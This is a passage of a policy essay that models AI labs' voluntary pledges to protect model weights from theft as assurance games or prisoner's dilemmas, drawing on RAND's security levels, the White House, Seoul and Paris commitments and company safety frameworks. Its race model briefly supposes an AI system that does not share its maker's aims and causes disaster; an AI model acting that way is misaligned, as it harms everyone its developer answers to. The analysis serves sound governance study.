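# Voluntary AI lab security pledges as an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma

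## The security pledges and the terms needed to analyse them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have more than once made voluntary public pledges to protect those models from theft. A company that keeps its pledges spends money and may slow its own research, while one that quietly does less avoids some of the expense and delay. Each company's willingness to comply may therefore depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two well-known models for such situations. In an *assurance game*, each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, while in a *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. What could make the pledges hold depends a good deal on which model fits the AI developers.

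### Model weights and what it takes to guard them

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called *weights*, which take up terabytes in the biggest systems. Training adjusts these weights until the model does its job well. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies.

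The case for guarding weights above all else is that a thief who copies them gets a trained model without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and some computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

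Losing the weights can also harm people outside the company. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but these protections work only while the developer alone holds the weights, as the evaluation organisation METR points out in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anyone with a copy can run the model unmonitored and remove its safeguards. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the developer. A leak cannot be undone, and by RAND's count at least one of the leading models of its day, and arguably two, had already leaked by 2024.

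So the company pays for security and outsiders enjoy much of the benefit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes this as a structural disincentive, because each further layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while gains such as lower national-security risk go to society at large. This argument concerns the very highest level of protection. At lower levels, a company has ordinary commercial reasons to protect its most valuable asset.

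To say how much protection is enough, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. Each security level (SL) is the protection that a developer needs against one class:

- SL1 can stop amateurs.
- SL2 can stop most professional attackers who work opportunistically and with moderate effort.
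- SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can stop most routine operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations.
- SL5 could plausibly stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

A developer cannot reach SL5 at short notice. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for that level, concentrates on buildings, hardware and organisational capacity that a developer must plan years ahead. A lab that waits to see what its rivals do before it starts planning will therefore reach SL5 late.

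### The joint pledges

Companies could use RAND's scale to make definite promises, but none of the three main joint pledges uses it. A separate RAND report on how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators get firms to adopt security standards provides a checklist for identifying what else the pledges leave out. Besides capable leadership and institutions, the report identifies security requirements, verification of compliance and enforcement as the foundations of a regulatory regime of this kind.

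The White House announced the earliest of the pledges on 21 July 2023. It was made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

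The clause's only standard for appropriate security is the protection that each company gives its other valuable trade secrets, and it applies to the insider-threat programme. A company that protects its trade secrets poorly could therefore meet the standard without protecting its weights well. The standard also reflects the harm that theft would do to the company, although the reason for a public pledge is the harm it would do to everyone else. The companies promise to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the text provides for no inspection of their security and no penalty for breaking the pledge. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien thought it unclear how forceful the commitments would be without legislation.

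The July security clause covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it did not require a lab to protect a new model that only equalled the best on the market. In September 2023, the White House announced eight more signatories, including Cohere, Nvidia and Palantir, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's text for that round, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same security clause but covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own previous best. Two signatories could therefore build equally powerful models but have different duties to protect them.

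In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced a more elaborate set of promises. All seven of the July 2023 companies signed, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. METR reports that four more have joined since. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) repeats the White House wording on weights, listing it as a current best practice. It adds that companies will explain how they plan to keep risks within limits, including by "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

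The commitments surrounding that phrase go further than those of 2023. Each company pledges to set thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. Poor security could therefore, in principle, stop a project. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and "robust" is not defined. The arrangements for checking compliance are also weak. Signatories will be open about how they carry out the commitments unless that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and they will explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess whether they comply. Companies can withhold details of their security on both grounds, sometimes rightly.

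The Seoul text has a provision for changing course but no penalty. The signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", and a company that changes its approach must publish the change with its reasons. A lab that lowers its own standard and announces it has therefore arguably kept its pledge. A lab has clearly broken the pledge only if it falls short without saying so, which is also the behaviour that outsiders are least able to see.

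The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the developer Sakana AI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both lists. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Google's absence matters to anyone who hopes that labs will match one another, because the signers learn nothing about the other leading competitors from the signatures of some.

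The Paris text contains no promise about the theft of weights. In it, developers acknowledge the risk that someone removes a model's safeguards, as a thief could, but the passage deals with openly released models. The nearest thing to a security standard is a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This provides for more inspection than the White House or Seoul texts do. But it covers weight security only if an authority has adopted a standard for it, and the declaration names none. For the developers' own models, outside evaluation is to happen "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no penalty either, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. The French and Dutch governments' versions list verification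 among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word.

### From joint pledges to company frameworks

Most of the detail on security is now in documents that the companies write themselves. At Seoul, each signatory pledged that before the next summit, in France, it would publish a framework for handling severe risks. METR publishes a comparison of these frameworks. The December 2025 edition, still on METR's website in November 2026, covers twelve companies. It includes ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories but omits IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

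Weight security appears in eleven of the twelve frameworks, all except Naver's, which makes it one of the most common elements. By comparison, METR found conditions for halting a model's development in eight. But the frameworks that include weight security differ widely in how much protection they promise. Google DeepMind recommends levels modelled on RAND's scale, such as SL2 for a model that gives significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and its recommendation at the top level depends on the whole field. Microsoft's framework sets protection for high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". xAI says its security is already sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. For its most dangerous category, Meta offers protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which weakens the promise as competition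 gets harder. NVIDIA's framework specifies only "rigorous security protocols".

An outsider could in principle test the claims that name a class of attacker, but nobody could show that a company had broken a pledge to be rigorous.

In California, these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The quoted passage sets no minimum level of security. A Californian developer may be legally bound to do what it has written down, but it still decides how much to commit to, and a company that expects its rivals to commit to weak security has a reason to do the same.

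### Payoffs, equilibria and the two readings

Suppose two labs have signed the same pledge. Without seeing the other's choice, each must decide whether to *keep* the pledge by meeting its standard or *skimp* by doing less and saying nothing. Pledges seldom specify exactly what counts as keeping them, but the analysis needs a clear threshold, such as "reach SL3".

A lab's *payoff* is a number that expresses how good the lab considers an outcome. It covers everything the lab cares about, including revenue, speed, reputation and, to the extent that its leaders care about it, harm to strangers. Game theorists traditionally label the four possible payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker's payoff).

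| | Lab B keeps | Lab B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps | A gets R, B gets R | A gets S, B gets T |
| Lab A skimps | A gets T, B gets S | A gets P, B gets P |

Lab A chooses the row and Lab B chooses the column. A compares R with T if B keeps, and S with P if B skimps. A choice is *dominant* if it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither lab can gain by changing only its own.

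In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. Skimping gives a lab the higher payoff whatever the other lab does, so it is dominant, and the only equilibrium is for both labs to skimp. Each then gets P, although both would have preferred R. An assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, has R > T, P > S and R > P. Each lab's best reply is to do the same as the other, so neither choice is dominant. There are two equilibria, one in which both labs keep the pledge and a worse one in which both skimp.

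In both games, a lab does worse as the only one paying for security than when both labs skimp (P > S), and mutual keeping beats mutual skimping (R > P). The games differ only in the order of T and R. The disagreement about the pledges is therefore about whether a lab that is certain its rival will keep the pledge still does better by skimping. Analysts can answer that with a numerical model once they have estimated the costs of security and the losses from theft. The table gives A and B identical payoffs for simplicity, but a rich lab protecting a lead could easily rank T and R differently from a struggling lab trying to catch up.

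If the pledges are an assurance game, each lab prefers to keep its pledge as long as its rivals keep theirs, and labs fall short because they doubt that the others will keep their pledges.

If the pledges are a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains by quietly skimping on security even when it is sure its rivals will keep their pledges. Labs will then keep their pledges only if something beyond the promise itself makes skimping worse for them than complying.

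Suppose a trusted inspector could certify that Lab B meets SL3. In an assurance game, the certificate removes A's only reason to skimp, and a matching certificate for A does the same for B, so credible information can be enough to make both labs keep their pledges. In a prisoner's dilemma, A merely learns from the certificate that it can collect T instead of P. The inspector would have to examine A as well, and a bad result would have to lower A's payoff by more than T − R, whether through a fine, a lost contract or the end of its rivals' cooperation. With a loss that large, A's best reply to a rival that keeps its pledge is to keep its own, and the labs then face the assurance game's problem of trusting each other.

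## How costs and benefits decide which game the labs are in

Whether a lab ranks R above T depends on what security costs it and what it gets in return. Five quantities determine all four payoffs, with the payoff when both labs skimp on security set to zero.

A lab that keeps the pledge pays a cost *c*, in money and delay, and gains *a* because its own secrets are safer. If its rival keeps the pledge too, the lab gains a further *s*, since neither lab's models are then easy to steal. If the rival skimps, the lab gets no *s* and loses *l* by falling behind. A lab that skimps while its rival keeps gains *g*. The payoffs are therefore:

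- R = a + s − c, when both labs keep
- S = a − c − l, when the lab keeps alone
- T = g, when the lab skimps alone
- P = 0, when both labs skimp

The gain g is only what a lab gets from having a rival that security has slowed down. A lab that skimps also saves c, but that saving is already in the comparison, because c appears in R and S but not in T or P.

### What the five quantities stand for

The first part of the cost c is staff time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes ASL-3, a tier of protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights, but not against states that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The planned ASL-3 controls listed in Anthropic (2026) include requiring several people to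 authorise access to the weights, making that access temporary, and requiring a reason for it. Each request would take up some of a researcher's day.

Protection against the most capable states costs far more. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to protect against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It proposes keeping the weights in an enclave in a single building, within a network that has no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from sending out the weights even if every other defence failed. But the lab would also have to use encrypted physical media to move large files between buildings, and training one model across several distant data centres might become infeasible.

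Much of c is delay. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how state-proof security affects researchers' daily work. They wait for approval before running experiments, cannot export large results, and discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues. They also cannot freely use the newest models to speed up their work, a restriction that slows them more as models do more of the research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026 that he personally saw no plausible way to achieve such security within about two years except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

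The private gain a is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by what a theft would cost the lab. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose a model cost $300 million and a limit on outgoing data cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. If a theft wiped out the whole investment, the limit would be worth 8% of $300 million, or $24 million a year. The real loss could be smaller because the lab still has its own copy, or larger if the model earns much more than it cost.

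The probabilities in that sum are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025 (RAND's earlier count was of leaks). This is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a competent spy agency would not advertise a success, but the lack of confirmed cases makes it easy for an executive to treat *a* as small. But the SL5 draft predicts that labs will get more and more of a model's value from using it internally to automate research. That would give them more to lose from theft, which would raise *a*.

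The shared gain s exists because a thief needs only one good model. If both labs limit outgoing data, a foreign state cannot get an equivalent model from either. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise states that its measures reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The gain s includes only the part of society's gain that the lab's leaders care about. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, suggests why even a fairly selfish lab might care. If thieves can immediately copy a model that speeds up AI research, its developer cannot take time for safety without being overtaken.

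The remaining two quantities, g and l, come from competition. Suppose Lab B moves its weights into an enclave and Lab A does not, so A releases its next model three months before B. The customers and recruits that A wins are part of g, and those that B loses are part of l. The two can differ, because A may also win customers from companies outside the pledge or use its new model to build the next one. The AI Lab Watch post argues that a company adopting SL5 alone would become less competitive, unless perhaps it became the US government's favoured partner. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind. Neither source gives a figure for g or l, and a company that would like to spend less on security has an obvious reason to blame its rivals.

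### Four cases

Let s = 5 and l = 1 throughout, in whatever unit the labs use to compare money, time and risk. Changing only the other three quantities can produce four different games.

| Game | c | a | g | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Deadlock | 8 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 0 | −7 |

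In *harmony*, a lab does better by keeping the pledge whatever the rival does. It gets 7 instead of 1 if the rival keeps the pledge, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival skimps. Such a pledge is easy to keep and changes little, because each lab would have bought the protection without it.

When security costs 4 and brings in only 2 on its own, a lab no longer wants to keep the pledge alone, because it would get −3, against 0 for skimping. If its rival keeps the pledge, however, the lab gets 3 for keeping it and only 1 for skimping. These payoffs make the pledge an assurance game. The next section covers how sure a lab must be that its rival will keep the pledge before it does so itself.

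If the value of a head start, g, rises from 1 to 5 and nothing else changes, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A lab whose rival keeps its pledge now gets 5 by skimping on security and 3 by keeping its own pledge, so it skimps. The rival has the same incentive, and both labs end up with 0. The game changes where T equals R, which is at g = a + s − c = 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. A lab that trusts its rival to keep the pledge will therefore keep it too at g = 2.9 but skimp at g = 3.1.

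Finally, if c rises to 8, mutual security leaves each lab with −1, so both would rather that nobody kept the pledge. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. Labs skimp on security in both deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, so the two are easy to confuse, but in deadlock the labs have no shared interest in an agreement and nothing to gain from inspecting each other. If the public still wants the security, it would have to pay the labs for it or compel them to provide it.

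A fifth game, *chicken*, is possible if security costs little and a head start is very valuable. With c = 1, a = 3 and g = 8, a lab prefers to skimp if its rival keeps the pledge (8 against 7) and to keep the pledge if its rival skimps (1 against 0). In this game, one lab keeps the pledge and the other takes advantage by skimping.

### The same two labs at different security levels

In the model, the same two labs can be in different games. A lab adds security in steps, and at each step it decides whether the extra protection is worth the extra cost. If a = 2, s = 5 and l = 1, the game changes with c as follows.

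| Extra cost c of the step | Game if g = 1 | Game if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Harmony | Harmony |
| 1 to 2 | Assurance game | Assurance game |
| 2 to 6 | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 to 7 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 7 | Deadlock | Deadlock |

In practice, a and s would also change from level to level. Still, the direction is plausible, because basic protection is probably worthwhile for a lab on its own, while protection against states, which slows research most, may not be. If a pledge "to secure model weights" names no level, the same two signatories can therefore be in a harmony game over passwords and a prisoner's dilemma over air-gapped networks. A lab's good record on basic measures is then poor evidence of whether it will adopt the more demanding ones.

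Google's recommendations follow this pattern to some extent. For a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, Google recommends a level slightly above SL2 and thinks higher levels are likely not warranted, given their "costs to innovation". It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. For a model that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities, it recommends SL4 despite the drawbacks, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Google attaches a milder version of that condition to all its levels, so the framework does not show exactly where Google thinks the drawbacks of more security begin to outweigh the benefits to itself.

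The leading labs may be close to the point where this matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that places both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes the assessments and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. If the assessments are right, the next large step for both companies is protection against states.

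Costs can also fall. The group behind the SL5 draft wants labs that prepare early to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where g = 5, cutting c from 4 to 1.5 raises R from 3 to 5.5, just above T. Each lab would then match a rival it trusted, even without inspections or punishment. A penalty for skimping has the same effect by lowering T, as the section on reputation discusses. However, labs can't buy everything they need to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that governments have classified intelligence about attackers that companies lack.

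### Interdependent security

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) worked out a closely related model for airlines. They asked when an airline would voluntarily pay to screen baggage, given that it also carries bags transferred from another airline and has no time to screen those.

In their example, an airline that does not screen faces a 20% chance that a bag it checked in itself destroys one of its planes. If its partner does not screen, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bag does so. The loss is 1,000 and screening costs 185. (The probabilities are absurdly high, to keep the numbers readable.) The expected costs to each airline are then:

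- If both screen, each pays 185.
- If one screens alone, it pays 185 and still expects to lose 100 to transferred bags, for a total of 285. Its partner expects to lose 200 to its own bags.
- If neither screens, each expects to lose 280. That is 200 from its own bags and 80 from transferred ones, because the 10% risk matters only in the 80% of cases where its own bags have not already destroyed the plane.

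Screening is worth 200 to an airline whose partner also screens, but only 180 to one whose partner doesn't, because a bag from the partner could still blow up the plane. If screening costs 185, each airline should therefore screen only if the other does, so the airlines are in an assurance game.

Kunreuther and Heal also show that if screening costs less than 180, each airline screens whatever the other does, which is harmony. If it costs between 200 and 280, neither screens, although both would be better off if both did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The same arithmetic gives deadlock above 280. In the notation used for the labs, the airlines have a = 180, s = 100, g = 80 and l = 0, so the border g = a + s − c falls at c = 200, where the prisoner's dilemma begins.

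The analogy with AI labs holds best when the goal is to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands. Suppose five labs have equally capable models, and four of the labs each have a 90% chance of getting through the year without a theft. If the fifth lab improves its own chance from 90% to 99%, the chance that no model is stolen rises by 5.9 percentage points, assuming thefts are independent. If the other four have only a 50% chance each, the same improvement adds 0.6 points. The fifth lab pays the same for security in both cases but gets about a tenth of the benefit in the second. Kunreuther and Heal's assumption that a second disaster adds no harm beyond the first also fits reasonably well, since a thief who has one such model gains little from another like it.

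The labs' problem is worse than the airlines' in one respect, because thieves can copy a stolen model as often as they like, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A stolen model therefore resembles a computer virus, which can spread from one unprotected machine to every other machine on its network. Kunreuther and Heal find that in a very large network of unprotected machines, the gain from protecting one of them falls to zero.

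But the analogy fails for a lab's own secrets. An airline that screens its bags can still lose its plane to a careless partner, but if thieves take Lab B's weights, Lab A keeps its own weights and whatever commercial advantage they give it. A rival's weakness therefore wipes out s but leaves most of a intact, unless thieves use the stolen model to break into A. The airline model also has no race, since an airline that screens does not fall behind for years (l = 0). Kunreuther and Heal even expect passengers to avoid airlines that stay out of a joint screening scheme. A model that omits l and limits g to free-riding will tend to make the labs' situation look more cooperative than it is.

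Attackers also choose their targets, which the baggage-bomb example does not account for, so Kunreuther and Heal treat burglary separately. If a burglar picks one of ten houses at random and one owner puts up a visible alarm, the risk to each of the others rises from one in ten to one in nine, which gives them more reason to buy alarms. A state that wants a leading model might likewise turn from a well-guarded lab to a weaker one. If attackers can tell which lab is which, this would raise *a* for the weaker lab and encourage it to catch up. Until it did, the public would gain very little, because the thief would just steal a different model.

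### Building AI and securing it

The prisoner's dilemma comes up more often in the larger debate over whether to build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) at all. Those who see an arms race argue that each side must build it because the other will. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds.

Suppose two developers can each build or pause, and that both get 0 if both pause. A developer that builds alone wins the race. With probability p its system turns out not to share its maker's aims and causes a disaster that costs everyone D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Pausing corresponds to keeping a pledge and building to skimping, so:

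- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W − pD
- P = −pD, since the even chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S = −(1 − p)W − pD

As long as p lies between 0 and 1, R is above P and P is above S, so which game the labs are in depends on whether T is above R. When p is less than W/(W + D), T is above R and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At any higher p it is an assurance game. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is at 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the crossover, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause runs no risk of losing.

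The model assumes that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. Suppose instead that either system could cause the disaster and that the two fail independently. If D is nine times W, the race is then an assurance game only when p is between 10% and about 11%. Above that range, the game is harmony, meaning that pausing is the better choice even if the rival builds, because a second system adds more danger than it removes.

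This model is about building AI, and its optimistic half does not transfer directly to securing it. Two labs that keep their security pledges are still racing, and mutual security costs each of them c, whereas mutual pausing costs nothing in the model. A lab that builds recklessly may destroy itself along with everyone else, but a lab that skimps on security raises the chance that a thief harms mostly other people. That harm enters the lab's payoffs only through s. In the prisoner's dilemma above, s would have to rise from 5 to more than 7 before a lab preferred to match a careful rival. If its leaders rate a catastrophic misuse of stolen weights at −100, mutual security would have to reduce the risk of one by a further two percentage points, or by a further 20 if they rate it at −10.

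The winner-only assumption must also be dropped, because a thief can steal a dangerous model from a second-place lab with poor security, whoever wins the race. In the model of building AI, dropping the assumption makes restraint more attractive, because a developer that pauses removes one source of danger. In security, dropping it makes investing in security less attractive to a lab with a careless rival, because a thief can steal the rival's model whatever the lab does.

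### Unequal labs and guessed payoffs

Real labs probably have different payoffs. A leading lab has more secrets worth stealing, which raises a, while a lab trying to catch up may gain more from each month saved, which raises g. A large technology company can also spread the cost of security over its other businesses.

Each lab can have its own row of the table, so the model allows for this. If Lab A has the assurance payoffs and Lab B has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, B skimps whatever A does. A knows this and skimps too, because it would get −3 by keeping the pledge alone and gets 0 by skimping, although it would have kept the pledge if B had. One lab with a strong enough temptation is therefore enough to break an agreement between two. If B has the harmony payoffs instead, it keeps the pledge whatever A does, and A then keeps it as well. If one lab has the harmony payoffs and the other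 has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the first keeps the pledge and the second takes advantage of it by skimping.

The same happens with Kunreuther and Heal's airlines if their costs are far enough apart. At costs of 170 and 210, one airline screens and the other does not. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis of unequal players and gives conditions for *tipping*, in which a change by some players leads the rest to follow. For the pledges, it therefore matters which lab moves. A lab that would have bought security anyway can reassure labs that will buy it only if others do, but it cannot by itself persuade a lab that gains more from a head start than from mutual security.

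A more serious problem is that the payoffs have to be guessed. The game depends only on their order, so an analyst does not need exact figures. In the assurance case R exceeds T by 2, so errors that total less than 2 do not move T above R. But the published evidence is not nearly that precise. It includes a share of staff for one middling level of security, rough development costs, and many statements that the top levels would be slow and expensive. Even an analyst who knew c, a and s exactly could not tell whether the labs were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma if g could be anywhere between 0 and 6, because the border is at 3.

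The labs also act on what their leaders believe the payoffs are, rather than on the true payoffs, and an insider's estimate can be as imprecise as an outsider's. Karnofsky thought that slowing down for the sake of state-proof security would be wrong for Anthropic as things stood. He wrote that it would "perhaps" be right if the rest of the field were certain to do the same, which he considered implausible. He therefore left open whether R is above T even for the lab he works for.

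## The assurance reading: labs that would match each other if they were sure

The two readings differ on the claim that Karnofsky qualifies with "perhaps." On the assurance reading, every leading lab would keep its security pledge if it knew that its rivals were keeping theirs. Labs may still skimp on security because none of them knows whether its rivals are doing so.

### Sen's assurance problem and the stag hunt

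The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the two problems in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much one generation should save for the next. In both problems, everyone would like everyone to save more. In Sen's *isolation paradox*, each person still prefers not to save, whatever the others do, so they need an enforced agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In his *assurance problem*, each person prefers to save as long as all the others do, so they need no enforcement, only assurance that the others will save.

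Game theorists usually illustrate the assurance problem with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who sees a hare can leave and catch it alone, but then he gets a small, certain meal and the others lose the stag. A rational hunter's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), preferred this game to the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the social contract. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to relations between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Two governments that want peace and low military spending may both arm, because each fears being the only one to disarm.

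Applied to the security pledges, the argument has five premises:

1. If all its rivals keep their pledges, a lab would rather keep its own than skimp (R > T).
2. If its rivals skimp, a lab would rather skimp too than pay for security alone (P > S).
3. A lab would rather that everyone kept the pledge than that everyone skimped (R > P).
4. A lab cannot see clearly what its rivals are doing.
5. A lab's confidence in its rivals is too low to justify the cost of keeping its own pledge.

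The claim about confidence needs its own argument, because a lab that is fairly unsure whether its rivals will keep their pledges may still do best by keeping its own. The payoffs determine how unsure it can be before breaking the pledge becomes the better choice.

### How sure a lab must be

Let p be the probability, in Lab A's judgement, that Lab B keeps its pledge. If A keeps its own pledge, its expected payoff is pR + (1 − p)S. If A skimps, its expected payoff is pT + (1 − p)P. Keeping is the better choice when

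p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

and the two choices are equally good at

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Here P − S is what A loses by keeping its pledge when B skimps, and R − T is what A loses by skimping when B keeps its pledge. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the surer A must be of B's compliance to keep its own pledge.

The assurance case in the previous section had R = 3, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, so p* = 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A lab that is 70% sure its rival will keep its pledge should keep its own. A lab that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance at 50%, should skimp, because keeping brings an average of 0 and skimping brings 0.5. Skimping is therefore *risk-dominant*, even though each lab would get 3 if both kept their pledges and 0 if both skimped. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the term for the choice with the higher average payoff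 against a rival who is equally likely to do either thing.

In terms of the five quantities behind the payoffs, the threshold is

p* = (c − a + l) / (s + l − g).

Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when they gain more from mutual cooperation, when they lose less by being exploited, and when they gain less by exploiting others. The formula shows how much each of these changes would help the labs cooperate.

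| Change to the assurance case | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None (c = 4, a = 2, s = 5, l = 1, g = 1) | 60% |
| Security gets cheaper (c falls to 3) | 40% |
| A lab that keeps alone does not fall behind (l falls to 0) | 50% |
| Mutual security is worth more (s rises to 7) | 43% |
| A head start is worth more (g rises to 2) | 75% |
| A head start is worth much more (g rises to 2.9) | 97% |

At g = 2.9 the labs are still in an assurance game, since the prisoner's dilemma begins only above 3. But a lab will skimp on security even if it is 95% sure its rival won't. An outsider watching two such labs would struggle to tell them from labs in a prisoner's dilemma, and an inspection programme that left even modest doubts would achieve nothing.

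Even a lab that knows its rival wants mutual security can't be sure the rival will keep its pledge, because the rival has doubts as well. Suppose A thinks there is a 45% chance that B has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will skimp whatever A does. A can then be at most 55% sure that B will keep its pledge, so A skimps, even though B may in fact be willing to match A. If B has the same suspicion about A, both skimp, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that its suspicion was right.

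### More labs, less tolerance for doubt

With more than two labs, the threshold applies to all of a lab's rivals together. Suppose there are six labs, and a single careless one spoils the shared benefit because thieves can steal what they want from that lab. Each lab must then be 60% sure that all five of its rivals are keeping their pledges. If the rivals' choices are independent, it has to be about 90% sure of each one (0.6 to the power 1/5). If it is only 80% sure of each, the chance that all five keep their pledges is 33%. METR counts twenty companies as having joined the Seoul commitments, and with that many, each lab would have to be about 97% sure of every other.

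These figures are somewhat too pessimistic because they assume that labs act independently. Labs hire from the same pool, buy from the same suppliers and react to the same news, so if one takes security seriously, the others are more likely to. In the extreme case where all five rivals act alike, 60% confidence in any one of them is enough.

Relaxing the assumption that one careless lab spoils everything may remove one reason for pessimism, but it gives labs a reason to skimp. If securing five labs out of six were enough to stop thieves, a lab that skimped while the others kept their pledges would still receive the shared gain of 5. It would get 1 + 5 = 6, against 3 for keeping its own pledge, so it would no longer want to match them. A lab whose models are well behind the best may be in this position, because few thieves would bother with it. The labs at the front could each ruin the result,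 which is part of why they want to match one another.

### What happens when people play these games

The best-known test of the effect of group size is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), by the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. They put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student picked a whole number from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others would pick. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each therefore earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7, and 70 cents if everyone picked 1. A student who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 earned 10 cents.

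In the first round, 31% of the students picked 7 and only 2% picked 1. After each round they learned the lowest number in their group, and those who had picked higher numbers moved down. By the tenth round, 72% were picking 1, and the lowest number in each of the seven groups was 1. When students played the game repeatedly with the same partner, most pairs reached 7.

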